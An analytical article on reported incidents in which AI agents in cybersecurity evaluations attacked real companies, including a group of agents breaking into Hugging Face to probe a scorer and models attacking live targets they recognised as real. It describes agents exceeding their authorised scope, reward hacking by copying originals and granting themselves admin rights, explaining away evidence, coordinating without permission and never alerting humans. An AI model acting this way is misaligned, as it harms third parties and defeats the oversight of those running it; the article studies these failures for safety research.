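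To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string, the "flag", as proof that it had broken into the practice target. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in, but they believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and reject any obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how this scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

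### What the agents wrote about the rules

The instructions limited each agent to using one specified flaw. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, and none concluded that the attack was an intended part of it. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another also noted that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

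A few agents kept some of their scruples, but not the ones that would have prevented the attack. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another had a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use the key that way, but kept using other stolen credentials. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, even though the group was breaking into a company at the time.

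None of them tried to tell a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that even considered it.

Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that the models were just completing a task and may not have thought of it as cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's account of the incident and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The reasoning that Wijk and colleagues published a month later makes Fortune's suggestion hard to defend. The employee may still be right, since an agent can know that it is breaking the rules without wanting to do damage.

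### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts

OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and attributes it to a rare combination of circumstances, including that many tasks may have had no legitimate solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Another was persistence. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working for long periods and to collaborate with other agents. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to end up in the group. An agent that gave up easily would have failed its impossible task and stopped.

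The third was the messages that agents sent one another, which drew the agents that read them away from their assigned goal.

OpenAI's report separately discusses reward hacking, which training had sometimes encouraged. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to change the time shown on a social media post. Its tools did not allow this, so it gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to make the change. When OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on.

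Some independent evidence suggests that reward hacking played a part. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, in which an agent could complete its task only by carrying out the attack. None of the eight production models it tested did so, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards did in 38% of runs. Anthropic made the attack easy on purpose, so the production models could probably have carried it out. The difference seems to be in what the models were inclined to do, and training on reward hacking is the likely cause. However, this was only one scenario, and Anthropic's models may respond to such training differently from OpenAI's.

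### Three models that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, involving six runs. The models had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a flag. The prompt said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration let them reach the real internet. They ran without classifiers or monitoring but kept their ordinary safety training, which makes these cases more informative about refusals than OpenAI's.

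Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it found the real company and broke into its systems, where it accessed several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its practice target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into a company's application.

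The models reacted differently when they saw signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself again that everything was simulated. The internal model recognised that its target was real and stopped. In July, Anthropic noted cautiously that the newest of the three models had behaved best.

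That comparison now looks much less encouraging. Anthropic later replayed the transcripts from chosen points, in some cases editing what the model saw, and counted how often the model continued.

| Model | What it did when the target looked real | What it did in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Continued, generally assuming that the real company was part of the exercise | Acted against the company in 69% of reruns, and in 67% with more evidence that the company was real. This fell to 23% with a banner stating that access was not permitted and 0% with a message prohibiting it |
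| Claude Mythos 5 | Explained the evidence away and continued | Stronger evidence raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. An unambiguous statement that the site was real stopped it from publishing the package there |
| Internal research model | Stopped | Stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, but always did when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real |

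So the internal model may have stopped by luck. If it had a 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, independent of the other sets, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the attack, the model clearly said that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. Yong and Bach found similar invented excuses in models reasoning about harmful requests, but here the model was excusing its own plan.

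Having no way to give up seems to have made things worse. When Anthropic told the internal model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. The later review found a fourth incident and a seventh run, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible. It tried to quit, but a fault in the test software stopped it, and it then broke into another organisation's machine. Anthropic has not studied that case as closely as the others.

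In simulated hacking tests with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would treat a real target.

### Bad test environments or bad behaviour

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* interprets Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not as separate failures by the models. The same outside partner had built the test environments in all four cases. In July, Anthropic had similarly described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

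Anthropic now describes the models' behaviour as misaligned and says it should not have inferred what they believed from what they said they believed. The two faults it identifies are biased reasoning about evidence and a reckless determination to finish the task.

The later view fits the evidence better. The faulty environments explain how the models reached the internet, and a properly isolated test would have prevented the harm. But a faulty environment cannot explain why Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at a company it knew to be real, without checking whether it had permission to be there. OpenAI's agents are even harder to excuse, because they broke out of their environment themselves and often acknowledged that they were exceeding their instructions.

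### How the four steps fare

The argument begins with the claim that jailbroken models give competent help with dangerous tasks. Neither disclosure tests this directly, because neither involved a jailbreak. But the Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence of competence than most misuse cases. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and used them against live systems, with no human attacker who might have supplied the skill. Anthropic's models mostly relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so their incidents provide less evidence of how skilled the models are.

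Some of the agents' competence in the Hugging Face attack came from working as a group. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together did things that no single agent of similar ability could have done, even with a very long time to work. The attack therefore shows less about what one copy of the model can do than readers might infer from the damage. A misaligned model that could run hundreds of copies would have the same advantage, but one confined to a single conversation would not.

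The next claim is that refusal training leaves the capability in place. Anthropic's models had been through safety training and could still hack, and neither of OpenAI's models was a helpful-only version. This agrees with the misuse cases, but like them it provides little evidence about whether safety training leaves knowledge of biological weapons intact.

The intrusions matter more for the third step, the claim that refusals would not reliably stop a model acting on aims of its own. Agents went well beyond what anyone had asked for, often after writing that they shouldn't, and the victims were real companies rather than characters in a staged test. OpenAI's case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the company had reduced the safeguards. The agents had also been told to hack something, so they had passed the point at which a model would normally refuse long before they reached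 Hugging Face.

Anthropic's models kept their safety training, but the prompt had misled them about where they were. A false statement that everything is a simulation works much like an attacker's pretext, even when nobody intends it to. Opus 4.7 is the most useful case because it knew the company was real and still attacked. In the reruns, it stopped completely when it received a message that access was prohibited. Its training evidently taught it to respect an explicit prohibition but not to look for one. Such training would be little help against a model secretly pursuing its own plan, since nobody would know to send the message.

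The intrusions support the fourth step most, that a model could use its abilities without an attacker's prompt. The agents at Hugging Face picked the target, planned the attack, divided up the work and built on one another's discoveries. Many agents were following instructions, but these came from a coordinating agent that sent hundreds of assignments during the wider effort to cheat.

Even these intrusions leave gaps in what the agents showed they could do. The agents started with a precise aim, to obtain a flag, so they did not have to turn a vague wish into a plan. They were also much better at breaking into a system than at judging whether doing so was useful. Wijk and colleagues note that agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and the check they were trying to defeat did not exist.

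### A changed prompt and an unchanged model

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the plain prompts that it uses for research models with the setup of Codex, its coding product, which has its own tools and a system prompt that encourages the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the Codex setup could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the baseline. (This is not the same as less than 1% of runs. If the baseline were 40% of runs, to invent a number, the new rate would be below 0.4%.)

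This is good evidence that propensity depends heavily on context. It does not show that capability stayed the same, because OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the models solved in each setup. Successful break-ins could have fallen because the models made fewer attempts or because fewer of their attempts worked. Fewer attempts is much more likely, since a new prompt doesn't erase anything a model has learned. But the tools changed along with the prompt, and different tools might have made some attacks harder. OpenAI could settle this by counting attempts and successes separately, and by checking that the models solved as many of the solvable tasks as before.

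Anthropic's reruns separate inclination from capability more cleanly. When the researchers added a short message to a transcript without changing the model, the share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company fell from 69% to zero. The model had already broken into that company in the original run, so the message cannot have worked by making it incapable of doing so.

A prompt's influence can also weaken over time. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three turns of its own activity came in between. Some of OpenAI's agents had been running for days. A system prompt might restrain an agent well early in such a run and less well later, especially if hundreds of other agents are urging it on.

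In a real product, much of the protection would have come from outside the model. OpenAI reports that its production safeguards would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and Anthropic found that its classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it examined closely. Both companies are judging their own products in hindsight. If they are right, these safeguards, rather than refusals by the models, make the public versions much safer than the tests suggest.

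### Whose aims they were

The argument concerns a model with goals of its own, and neither company found a clear example. Anthropic saw no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its incidents. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. The agents' aims grew out of hacking tasks that people had set, and being willing to do anything to pass a test is different from having an unrelated goal.

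How OpenAI's agents treated one another is harder to fit into this description. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. One had a large budget left when the group pressed it to sacrifice its run, and it agreed, reasoning that its chances were already poor. Nobody had told these agents to help the group, and doing so sometimes conflicted with their assigned goal. OpenAI thinks the habit of unauthorised collaboration spread from training in which working with other agents was useful. Helping the group was at least an aim that OpenAI did not intend, although a fairly mild one.

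Wijk and colleagues describe weaknesses in the evidence about what the agents were thinking. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and the researchers could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. The finding that attacking agents knew they were out of bounds comes from searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, though the researchers say they noted any omission that was important to their conclusions.

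Anthropic investigated its own models and relied on language models to grade the results. Its reruns began partway through transcripts in which the model had often already misbehaved, which may have made further misbehaviour more likely. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR broad access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

The METR and Redwood investigation covered only the period up to 13 July. Its agreed questions did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The agent that left Hugging Face's machines running and the one that vetoed the email suggest that these models were reluctant to do some things, but two agents are too few to show how far that reluctance went.
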